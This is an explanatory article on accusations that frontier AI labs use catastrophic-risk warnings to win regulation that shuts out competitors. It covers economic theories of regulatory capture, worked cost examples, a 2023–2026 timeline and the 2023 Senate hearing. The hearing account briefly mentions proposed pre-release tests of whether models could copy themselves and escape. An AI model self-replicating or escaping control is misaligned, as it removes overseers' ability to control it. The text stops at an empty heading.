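# Regulatory capture accusations against safety-focused AI labs and their allies

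## What does the accusation claim, and what would prove it?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that hurt start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Critics had been making much the same charge against several companies since 2023. They usually argue that the firms building the most powerful AI systems frighten lawmakers by warning that those systems could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and that lawmakers then pass rules so expensive to follow that only those firms can afford to comply.

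Critics mainly accuse the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many also accuse nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety, and the philanthropies that fund them. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, calls these safety advocates the "Baptists" of an older theory, in which sincere moral campaigners win a ban on liquor sales and bootleggers profit from it.

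The accusers have less in common. Some develop open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and others are venture investors whose start-ups would have to pay for compliance. Both groups stand to lose money from strict rules. AI ethics scholars, who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Officials such as Sacks object to the state laws themselves.

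### One name for opposite outcomes

In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined regulatory capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that oversee them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law review article against technology-specific legislation, quotes the review.

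Neither sense fits the AI dispute well. The broad one covers every successful lobbyist, including a charity that wins a clean-air law. The narrow one requires a monopoly and an agency, but when the accusation spread in 2023 there were several competing labs and no dedicated US regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014) give a more usable definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. Their definition covers the writing of statutes as well as the conduct of agencies.

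An industry can shape regulation to its advantage in two ways. In entry-barring capture, established firms (incumbents) obtain rules that protect them from new competitors. This was the economist George Stigler's main worry. His 1971 article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive", firms get rules blocked, delayed or made ineffective.

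Sacks and Dickinson both allege the first kind. Dickinson argues that dominant technology firms present their own internal practices as "best practices" knowing that poorer rivals will struggle to copy them. But the 17 AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) mainly feared missing, weak or lopsided regulation. All of these people use the word "capture", but some want the opposite remedy from others. Proof that a lab had gutted a bill would support the experts' worry and usually count against Sacks's claim.

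A single law can draw both complaints, that industry weakened it and that it makes it harder for smaller firms to compete. Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and industry lobbyists helped to weaken it. It still imposed compliance costs that large firms could absorb more easily than small ones. Dickinson adds that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

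Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. Part of the reason is that every firm in an industry gains from lower costs, while an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others, so it is harder to get them all to support one. This gives some reason to start out sceptical of claims that firms want regulation in order to keep competitors out. It is perhaps not a strong reason, because Moss and Carpenter link the change partly to the decline of regulators that oversee a single industry, and a licensing agency for frontier AI would be such a regulator.

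Some of the accusers could also be accused of seeking capture that weakens regulation. Carpenter and Moss say one tool of this kind of capture is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. They cite two federal banking regulators that blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders in the 1990s and early 2000s. A company or investor that campaigns for a federal override of state AI laws, with little to replace them, is open to the same suspicion as a lab that campaigns for licensing.

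### Motive, influence and effect

The accusation makes three separate claims: that the warnings are self-serving, that the warnings or the lobbying that went with them moved policy, and that the resulting policy favours incumbents. Sacks's post makes all three, with "fear-mongering" as the claim about motive, "principally responsible" as the claim about influence, and the damage to start-ups as the claim about effect. The full accusation is true only if all three claims are true, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them.

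Motive is the easiest part of the accusation to allege, but it proves the least. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission grew, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected, not what the commission did. Likewise, a leaked email or a convenient investment in an AI company may suggest a motive, but it doesn't prove capture. A warning that serves the interests of the person giving it may also be correct.

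Evidence cited for influence often shows only access. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She argues that they shaped how the hearings framed AI and which forms of governance sounded reasonable. That makes influence plausible, but Congress passed no licensing law as a result of the hearings, so anyone who cites them as proof of capture that keeps out competitors still has to identify a policy that the industry changed.

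*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, sets out 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and reports 249 matching cases in 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The count is useful as a summary of what people report about the industry, but a match doesn't establish that a rule changed, or in which direction.

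Carpenter and Moss argue that economists have most often gone wrong in judging effect. Stigler proposed inferring a law's true purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll answered that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is practically certain to find some. For example, once large textile firms had paid to comply with US workplace standards for cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi read their silence as a wish to keep newcomers out. That may have been their motive, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or public support for the standards would produce the same stability. Much the same argument will come up over labs that endorse a safety law whose requirements they already meet.

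An industry can appear to benefit from a regulatory decision without having had any detectable influence over it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to established stations that wanted to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure, according to Moss and Carpenter. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had backed the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

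### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition into three conditions. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

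The split into motive, influence and effect loosely matches these three conditions. Motive relates to the intent in the third condition, influence to the action and causation in that same condition, and effect to the second condition. The accusation usually omits the first condition, the public interest. Engstrom's (2013) first complaint about talk of capture is that nobody can say policy has strayed from the public interest without first saying what that interest is.

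Identifying the public interest is unusually hard for AI. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests one workable measure, which is to infer it from statutes that Congress has passed and that have survived in the courts. That helps when an agency drifts from its mandate, but not when critics say the statute itself is captured. The value of a frontier AI rule also depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. A licensing scheme that shut out a dozen start-ups might be well justified if advanced models carried a serious chance of mass death, but would do harm for almost no benefit if they carried none. Two people who agree on every fact about lobbying can therefore disagree about capture because they disagree about the risk.

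The third condition is demanding too, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may lead scholars to miss real cases. They accept that risk because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Even their best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until it was abolished, doesn't clearly meet the condition, and they call the proof of industry action and intent "elusive". Accusations about AI laws that are only months old will probably go unproven too, but that wouldn't show they are false.

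Some scholars would require less proof. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated firms propose, since this suggests a failure of precaution. His rule suits cases where firms seek weaker regulation, but it fits badly when a company asks for more precaution than the government had planned, which is what the labs' critics find suspicious. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, adds that scholars have no agreed unit for how much bias amounts to capture. It is unclear, for example, whether one softened rule or one skipped inspection would be enough.

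Moss and Carpenter deal with degree by asking what the rule is still worth. Let *B* be a regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the minimum net value that makes a policy worth having. Capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

and weak when the rule still clears the minimum. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a minimum of zero, capture that destroys 3 units leaves a law worth keeping and repairing, while capture that destroys 7 leaves one that the public would be better off replacing or repealing. Nobody has such numbers for AI law. The formula matters here because critics so often go straight from "the labs shaped this" to "scrap it", and that step needs evidence about the size of *C*.

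The test also applies to groups other than labs. Carpenter and Moss note that unions or activists could capture regulation, for instance if they value safety more than the public does, so safety nonprofits can meet the test for capture without taking any industry money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the established interests that AI threatens, including universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies. The later sections apply the three conditions to labs, allies, rivals and accusers.

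### The rules in dispute

Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug. The charge of barring entry is most plausible here, because a regulator can refuse a newcomer outright, and even a delay costs money. A transparency law requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to train or release a model. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is a transparency law.

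Many of these rules apply only above a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

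That falls below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes "systemic risk", and far below California's 10²⁶. Such thresholds are the usual answer to the charge that safety laws crush small firms. How well that answer holds up depends on how soon smaller developers reach them.

Open-weight models raise a separate difficulty because a developer that has published the trained parameters can't recall the copies, watch how people use them, or stop others from removing its safeguards. A rule that assumes the developer stays in control may be easy to follow for a company that runs its model on its own servers and impossible for one that gives the model away.

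### Timeline

- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a Center for AI Safety statement on the risk of extinction.
- October 2023: The machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun publicly accuse large AI companies of stoking fear to win rules that would hurt open models.
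- November 2023: The British government hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety plans and audits on developers of the costliest models.
- August 2025: The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, help to launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates).
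- September and October 2025: Newsom signs SB 53. Two weeks later Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- November 2026: Americans are due to vote in the first midterm elections since the AI industry's super PACs appeared.

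## How can a safety rule profit the companies that ask for it?

Complying with regulation costs money, so a firm that asks for it needs some gain to offset the cost. That gain can be innocent, as when a rule reassures customers, heads off a harsher rule, or prevents an accident that would ruin the whole industry. The capture accusation rests on the narrower claim that the rule is profitable because it hurts competitors. Economists worked out decades ago when that is likely to be true.

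### Why an industry might prefer a rule to cash

In the 1960s American oil refiners benefited from import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler estimated that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that it didn't lobby for cash because existing refiners would have had to share the subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He generalized from this case, hypothesizing that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry into its market.

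One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Another was interstate trucking, where the number of licensed companies had fallen for decades even though the freight they hauled had grown enormously and would-be truckers were still filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

Industries also seek rules against substitutes. In Stigler's example, butter producers want to suppress margarine. A lab that sells access to a model on its own servers faces a similar substitute in free open-weight models, so the theory implies that it has a reason to favour rules that open-weight developers can't easily follow.

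Stigler tested his approach on the weight limits that states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The limits broadly followed that pattern. His three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, for which the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to provide much evidence. The railroads' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railroad between them, could carry only 7,000 pounds, compared with 14,000 for a truck that served one.

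Stigler also argued, in a less often quoted passage, that small firms have more influence over a legislature than over a market, so they tend to get a better deal than efficiency would justify. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. If AI lawmaking works the same way, legislators will tend to spare small developers even when large ones helped draft the law.

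Stigler's claim that industry as a rule acquires regulation, and that regulation works mainly for industry's benefit, is too strong. An essay in ProMarket lists this first among five weaknesses of his article. The economist Sam Peltzman offered a correction in 1976. By then consumer groups had won some large victories. According to Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), these victories helped persuade economists that officials arbitrate between competing interests and don't always side with business.

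In Peltzman's model, a regulator chooses a price *p* to maximise political support, *M*(*p*, *π*), which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit, *π*. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small cut from there costs the industry almost nothing and pleases every customer. A regulator who wants votes will therefore set the price below the monopoly level. Consumers are less well protected when they don't notice what they are losing, and few voters would notice that a licensing rule had kept a better chatbot from existing.

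Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how companies can benefit from a rule that others support for different reasons. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and expected companies to welcome his efforts to cut costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who support the same Sunday closing laws as Baptists because the laws shut the legal bars. Regulators are content too, because a simple ban is easy to administer.

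R Street's comparison of safety advocates to Baptists fits the labs awkwardly because the labs issue many of the catastrophic-risk warnings themselves, so they would have to be both Baptists and bootleggers.

Yandle noticed that regulation can also hamper the bootleggers, the firms that asked for it, when the technology it protects becomes obsolete. AI methods change quickly, so a lab would take a considerable risk by lobbying for rules built around the way it trains models now.

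### When raising a rival's costs pays

Firms usually compete by cutting prices or improving products, but they can also raise their competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that this is often the better strategy. A price war loses money now in the hope of profit later, whereas a rival with higher costs starts selling less right away, even if it never leaves the market. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

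Their model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small ones that take the market price as given. When the fringe's costs rise, it supplies less and the price goes up. The dominant firm's own costs may go up too. If it keeps its output unchanged, it gains when

Δ*p* > Δ*AC*

where Δ*p* is the rise in price and Δ*AC* is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost per unit. This is sufficient for a profit, because the firm can usually do better still by adjusting its output.

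How much the price rises depends on the market. Let Δ*MC* be the increase in what it costs the fringe to produce one more unit, *σ* the dominant firm's market share, *ε* the responsiveness of customers' demand to price, and *ε*ₛ the responsiveness of the fringe's supply. For small changes, the set-up implies

Δ*p* = Δ*MC* × (1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ / [(1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ + *ε*]

Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, *ε*ₛ is 2 and *ε* is 1. Each extra dollar of cost for the fringe then raises the price by about 44 cents, so the dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than 44 cents to its own average cost. With 90% of the market, the figure drops to 17 cents. A firm with nearly all the customers gains little from burdening its few remaining competitors, although it may still want to prevent new ones.

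AI compliance fits Salop and Scheffman's model imperfectly. *Raising rivals fixed costs* points out that they dealt with variable costs, which grow with output, whereas a safety plan costs roughly the same to write whether an AI system has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't change the price of the next unit, so it helps an incumbent only if it drives a competitor out or deters one from entering. Salop and Scheffman mention these effects, but their pricing condition doesn't capture them.

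Some economists rejected theories of raising rivals' costs altogether. A 1990 critique in a Cato Institute magazine held that they were no more valid than the discredited stories about predatory pricing, in which the aggressor always has to lose more than its victims. That objection seems weaker when a government imposes the cost because, unlike a private boycott, which can collapse, a statute binds everyone until the legislature repeals it.

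Customers usually lose from these strategies because prices go up. Salop and Scheffman allow an exception when the strategy also increases demand, because that gain has to be weighed against the higher price. A credible safety rule might increase demand, for example by making hospitals willing to use AI systems they would otherwise avoid. The incumbent would then profit, and the public might benefit too.

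### An illustrative example

As a made-up example, suppose a disclosure law costs every AI developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.1% of revenue for an incumbent with $10 billion in sales and 20% for a newcomer with $50 million. The incumbent still loses $10 million a year, so it gains overall only if the law deters rivals that would have taken more than that from its annual profit. Critics of safety laws often compare the percentages without considering this condition.

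It wouldn't take much competition to cost the incumbent $10 million in profit. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, a single start-up with $50 million in sales could cause that loss by winning all its customers from the incumbent. Competition on price would do so faster, since a price cut of 0.1% on $10 billion of sales also costs $10 million.

It is harder to show that a safety rule would deter competitors. A developer about to spend $1 billion on training a model probably won't give up because of compliance costs equal to 1% of that. Small firms are the most likely to be deterred, but many of them pay to build applications on an incumbent's model, so the incumbent would lose customers.

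If the rule exempts every firm with revenue below $500 million, the newcomer pays nothing and enters as before, while the incumbent pays $10 million and gets no protection from it. A smaller problem remains, because a growing company owes $10 million once it crosses the threshold. At a 20% profit margin, it needs another $50 million in sales to earn that back. This might slow a mid-sized challenger a little, but $10 million is only 2% of revenue at the threshold, which is a weak barrier to a firm that is growing fast.

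Finally, suppose the rule has no exemption and requires a licence that takes six months to obtain instead of disclosure. If the newcomer spends $10 million a month on staff and rented computers while it waits, the delay costs $60 million, which is six times the cost of the paperwork and more than its annual revenue. If a model stays competitive for only a year, the delay also uses up half of that time. Investors may not fund a company that could run out of money before it is allowed to sell anything.

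A slow licensing agency delays the incumbent's new models as well as its rivals'. The incumbent can keep selling its older models, but if a new one would have added $100 million a month in profit, a six-month delay costs it $600 million. To break even, it would have to gain at least that much from reduced competition. Slow licensing therefore appeals mainly to an incumbent that expects faster approval than its rivals, or whose existing models are good enough that it would prefer that no one release new ones.

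| Rule | Newcomer pays | Incumbent pays | Incumbent gains if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure for all | $10 million | $10 million | deterred rivals would have taken over $10 million of its profit |
| Disclosure above $500 million in revenue | nothing | $10 million | the threshold holds back larger challengers enough to cover the bill |
| Licence with a six-month review | $70 million | $10 million plus up to $600 million in delayed profit | rivals suffer enough from the wait, or it gets quicker approval |

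Delay costs money in regulated industries. Stigler cites a finding that the administrative costs and delays of federal review made gas sold across US state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state.

### The regulator who depends on the firm

Even a well-meaning agency needs information about the industry it regulates, and the regulated firm usually knows the most. Laffont and Tirole modeled this problem and published the final version in 1991. Their model has a firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that decides policy but relies on the agency for information.

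The firm's technology is either cheap or expensive to run, and only the firm knows which for certain. If the technology is cheap, the firm wants Congress to think it is expensive, so that Congress will pay the firm as if its costs were high and the firm can keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof. It can give the proof to Congress or pretend it found nothing, but it can't forge evidence.

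This gives the firm a reason to reward silence. Laffont and Tirole think that outright bribes are less common than the prospect of a later job, personal friendship, or simply not criticising the agency in public. If the firm stands to lose *Δ* from disclosure, and a favour worth $1 to the agency costs it 1 + *λ* dollars, the most it can offer is

*Δ* / (1 + *λ*)

If $10 million is at stake and *λ* is 0.25, dishonesty is worth $8 million to the agency. Congress can make honesty worth at least as much, or it can reduce the stakes with blunter rules that leave the agency less discretion.

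Pressure groups with opposed aims can want the same information kept from Congress. When Congress doesn't know a regulated firm's costs, it holds down production to limit how much the firm can overcharge. The firm still keeps some excess profit, and environmentalists like the lower output because it means less pollution. Similarly, an AI lab and a safety group might both prefer that Congress not learn how cheaply developers could make models safe.

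Still, the model supports the accusation against the labs less than its title suggests. In the model, a firm gains power by hiding information, whereas critics complain that the labs publicise danger too loudly. The model better fits the worry that capture will weaken regulation, for instance if a lab discovered a dangerous ability and persuaded its regulator to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification.

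### What happened in other industries

Peltzman later pointed to two rules that may do good and still favour big firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but he says the costs of the reforms drove out many small banks. But small American banks had been disappearing for decades before 2010, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

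Better measurements exist for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. A comparison over time also can't completely separate the law's effects from other changes in the store, though it is hard to attribute a fall in entry of one half to those changes alone.

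*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors.

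These studies show that a rule written for the public can protect incumbents. They don't show that incumbents obtained the rule for that purpose, which is what the accusation alleges, and American technology companies had lobbied hard to soften the regulation while it was being drafted. The law also relaxed some record-keeping duties for small companies, but it had no general exemption for them like the one in the worked example.

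The American meat inspection law of 1906 is the classic example of regulation that an industry wanted. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest packers had long favoured federal inspection. European governments had restricted American meat in the 1880s, and an official stamp helped to reopen those markets. Inspection also imposed standards on smaller competitors. In the more familiar account, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public and Congress forced the packers to clean up.

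The packers welcomed an inspection law, but they fought over its terms and weakened it. An early version of the 1906 bill would have charged them for inspection and required dates on canned meat. The final law dropped the dates and provided $3 million a year in taxpayer money to cover inspection. Much of the packers' gain probably came from customers who trusted the meat more. Kolko's evidence about what the packers wanted is stronger than any evidence that inspection drove small packers out of business.

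Incumbents have also fought rules that turned out well. American carmakers resisted a federal requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts through the 1970s, and the Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled the withdrawal unlawful and said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. The federal road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017.

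Unlike a licence, the airbag rule gave carmakers little protection from newcomers, and it added a cost to every car, including those of the largest manufacturers. The manufacturers opposed it, as Stigler's theory would predict. An industry's opposition or support is a poor guide to whether a rule is worth having.

### Licensing frontier AI

Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture, and that powerful incumbents could exploit them for economic or political advantage. The theories above partly support this. A handful of labs would each have a large stake in a licensing decision, while the harm from losing a potential competitor would be spread thinly over millions of users. The labs would also know far more than the agency about the models under review. This argument about vulnerability can help legislators see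 what to guard against if they create a licensing agency, but it can't establish that the labs have captured anything.

Some features of AI would make a licence less valuable to its holders. Stigler observed that entry controls do little for an industry when newcomers are hard to police or substitutes are beyond the regulator's reach. An American licence wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model, and American customers could download it unless the government also tried to prevent that. The licensed labs would then bear the cost of review while some of their competitors avoided it.

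Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a way to regulate AI without giving one agency control over who can enter the market. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that government authorise private bodies to certify developers against safety standards. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models.

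A newcomer under Ball's scheme could still release a model without a certificate, so no official could shut it out. Several certifiers could also compete, which would make it harder for an incumbent to capture all of them. But certifiers that compete for the labs' business may do so by being lenient. Ball would have the government oversee certifiers, with the power to withdraw their authorisation, but that again requires officials who can tell good testing from bad.

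The liability protection could also create a barrier to entry. If certification were expensive, large labs would buy protection from lawsuits, and smaller labs would have to face them without it. This would disadvantage smaller labs less than a ban would, and the effect would depend on the fee and on how often courts held developers liable for misuse. Ball's approach seems to reduce the risk of capture that keeps new companies out, but somewhat increase the risk that the standards end up weak.

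### Predictions that evidence could contradict

Capture theory is of little use here if every action by a lab counts as confirmation. A lab that endorses a rule might want to exclude rivals, and a lab that opposes one might want to escape scrutiny. The details of what it asks for are more informative:

- A lab seeking to bar entry should prefer licences to disclosure and resist exemptions for small developers. If it asks for such exemptions and they cover its likely challengers, it is giving away the benefit that critics say it wants.
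- Its support should depend on who bears the cost. It should favour duties that it already meets and its rivals don't, and lose interest in rules that mainly burden itself.
- If open-weight models are the main target, lobbying for restrictions on them should grow as they take more of the lab's customers.
- Once a rule is in force, fewer developers should enter the part of the market it covers, and some should stay just below its threshold. Under a licence, newcomers should also wait longer for approval than incumbents with comparable models.

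A lab that believes in a safety practice will probably adopt it before asking for a law, so its support for duties it already meets is weak evidence of a bad motive. Requests that would burden the lab more than its competitors are better evidence of its motives, because a lab trying only to keep competitors out would have no reason to make them. It might still make them to improve its reputation or avoid something worse, so its private lobbying matters as much as its public requests.

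## Why did prominent AI researchers make the charge in 2023?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful AI models. Two weeks later, he and the heads of two main competitors, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Anyone who knew George Stigler's theory of regulation could suspect that they were trying to frighten lawmakers into creating a barrier to entry. By the end of the year, the leading machine learning researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng had accused AI companies of doing this, as had several venture investors.

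### What the labs had asked for

Sam Altman testified on 16 May before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors to verify the results.

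Altman also said that start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers with less capable models could carry on under "a different framework". He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest line to draw, but that he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and warned that an agency might impose a burden that OpenAI could bear but a smaller company couldn't. Smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", he said, because a small model can also do great harm.

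Altman's request for licences fits the charge that he was trying to keep competitors out, but his proposal to exempt small developers doesn't. That exemption wouldn't have covered a company that wanted to release an open-weight model as capable as OpenAI's. The company would have needed a licence, and might have struggled to get one, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. In 2023 the American company most likely to build such a model was Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist.

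Two of Altman's other answers look worse for him. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate AI, and Altman replied that it had benefits as well as dangers, since regulators would have fewer developers to watch. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. Kennedy had raised the subject, but capture theorists warn about companies suggesting who should regulate them.

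The Senate Judiciary Committee transcript is weaker evidence that Altman changed anyone's mind. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. Marcus, who didn't run a frontier lab, wanted AI products to go through a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before a company released them to 100 million people. IBM, a much older incumbent than OpenAI, opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI.

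Marcus brought up regulatory capture as a danger of the agency he supported. He worried that Congress might appear to act while "we just keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead.

The Center for AI Safety then published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the day of publication.

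The statement didn't mention licences or any other policy, but people immediately questioned the motives behind it. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline that day whether it was a marketing ploy. The linguist Emily Bender called it a distraction from the companies' own practices, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made a similar complaint.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* described the licensing idea in more detail. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote the paper with academics and think-tank researchers. It proposed safety standards and registration and reporting requirements, and listed licensing as one way to enforce the standards. Critics could now cite a policy proposal that lab employees had helped write.

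### Accusations of bad faith

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge in an essay published on 6 June (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed Yandle's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He expected only the bootleggers to get what they wanted.

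Bill Gurley, of the venture firm Benchmark, gave a conference talk on regulatory capture in September. Most of his examples came from other industries, including telecommunications and electronic health records. He argued that AI companies were going to Washington for the same reason, and that they were afraid of open-source competition.

In X posts that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun wrote on 29 October that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was answering Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk and had just praised European leaders for taking extinction seriously. LeCun feared that regulation would wipe out open-source AI and leave a few companies from the American West Coast and China in control of what everyone reads and watches. Two days later he wrote that at least one large technology company, meaning his employer,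 was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk".

Ng had co-founded Google Brain, a Google AI research group, and taught Altman at Stanford. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023), he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

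Both researchers accepted some regulation. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, a November 2023 letter in his newsletter, Ng praised the parts of the EU's AI Act that covered uses such as sorting job applications, but objected to reporting duties for anyone who trains a general-purpose model. LeCun made the same distinction between products and research, and IBM had taken a similar position at the Senate hearing.

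The main evidence for bad faith was that open models did threaten the companies' business. In a memo leaked in May, a Google employee had argued that open-source developers were catching up quickly and cheaply, so at least one person at a large lab saw the threat. But the employee recommended that Google work with the open-source community, not that it ask the government for protection.

### Warnings about an unintended effect

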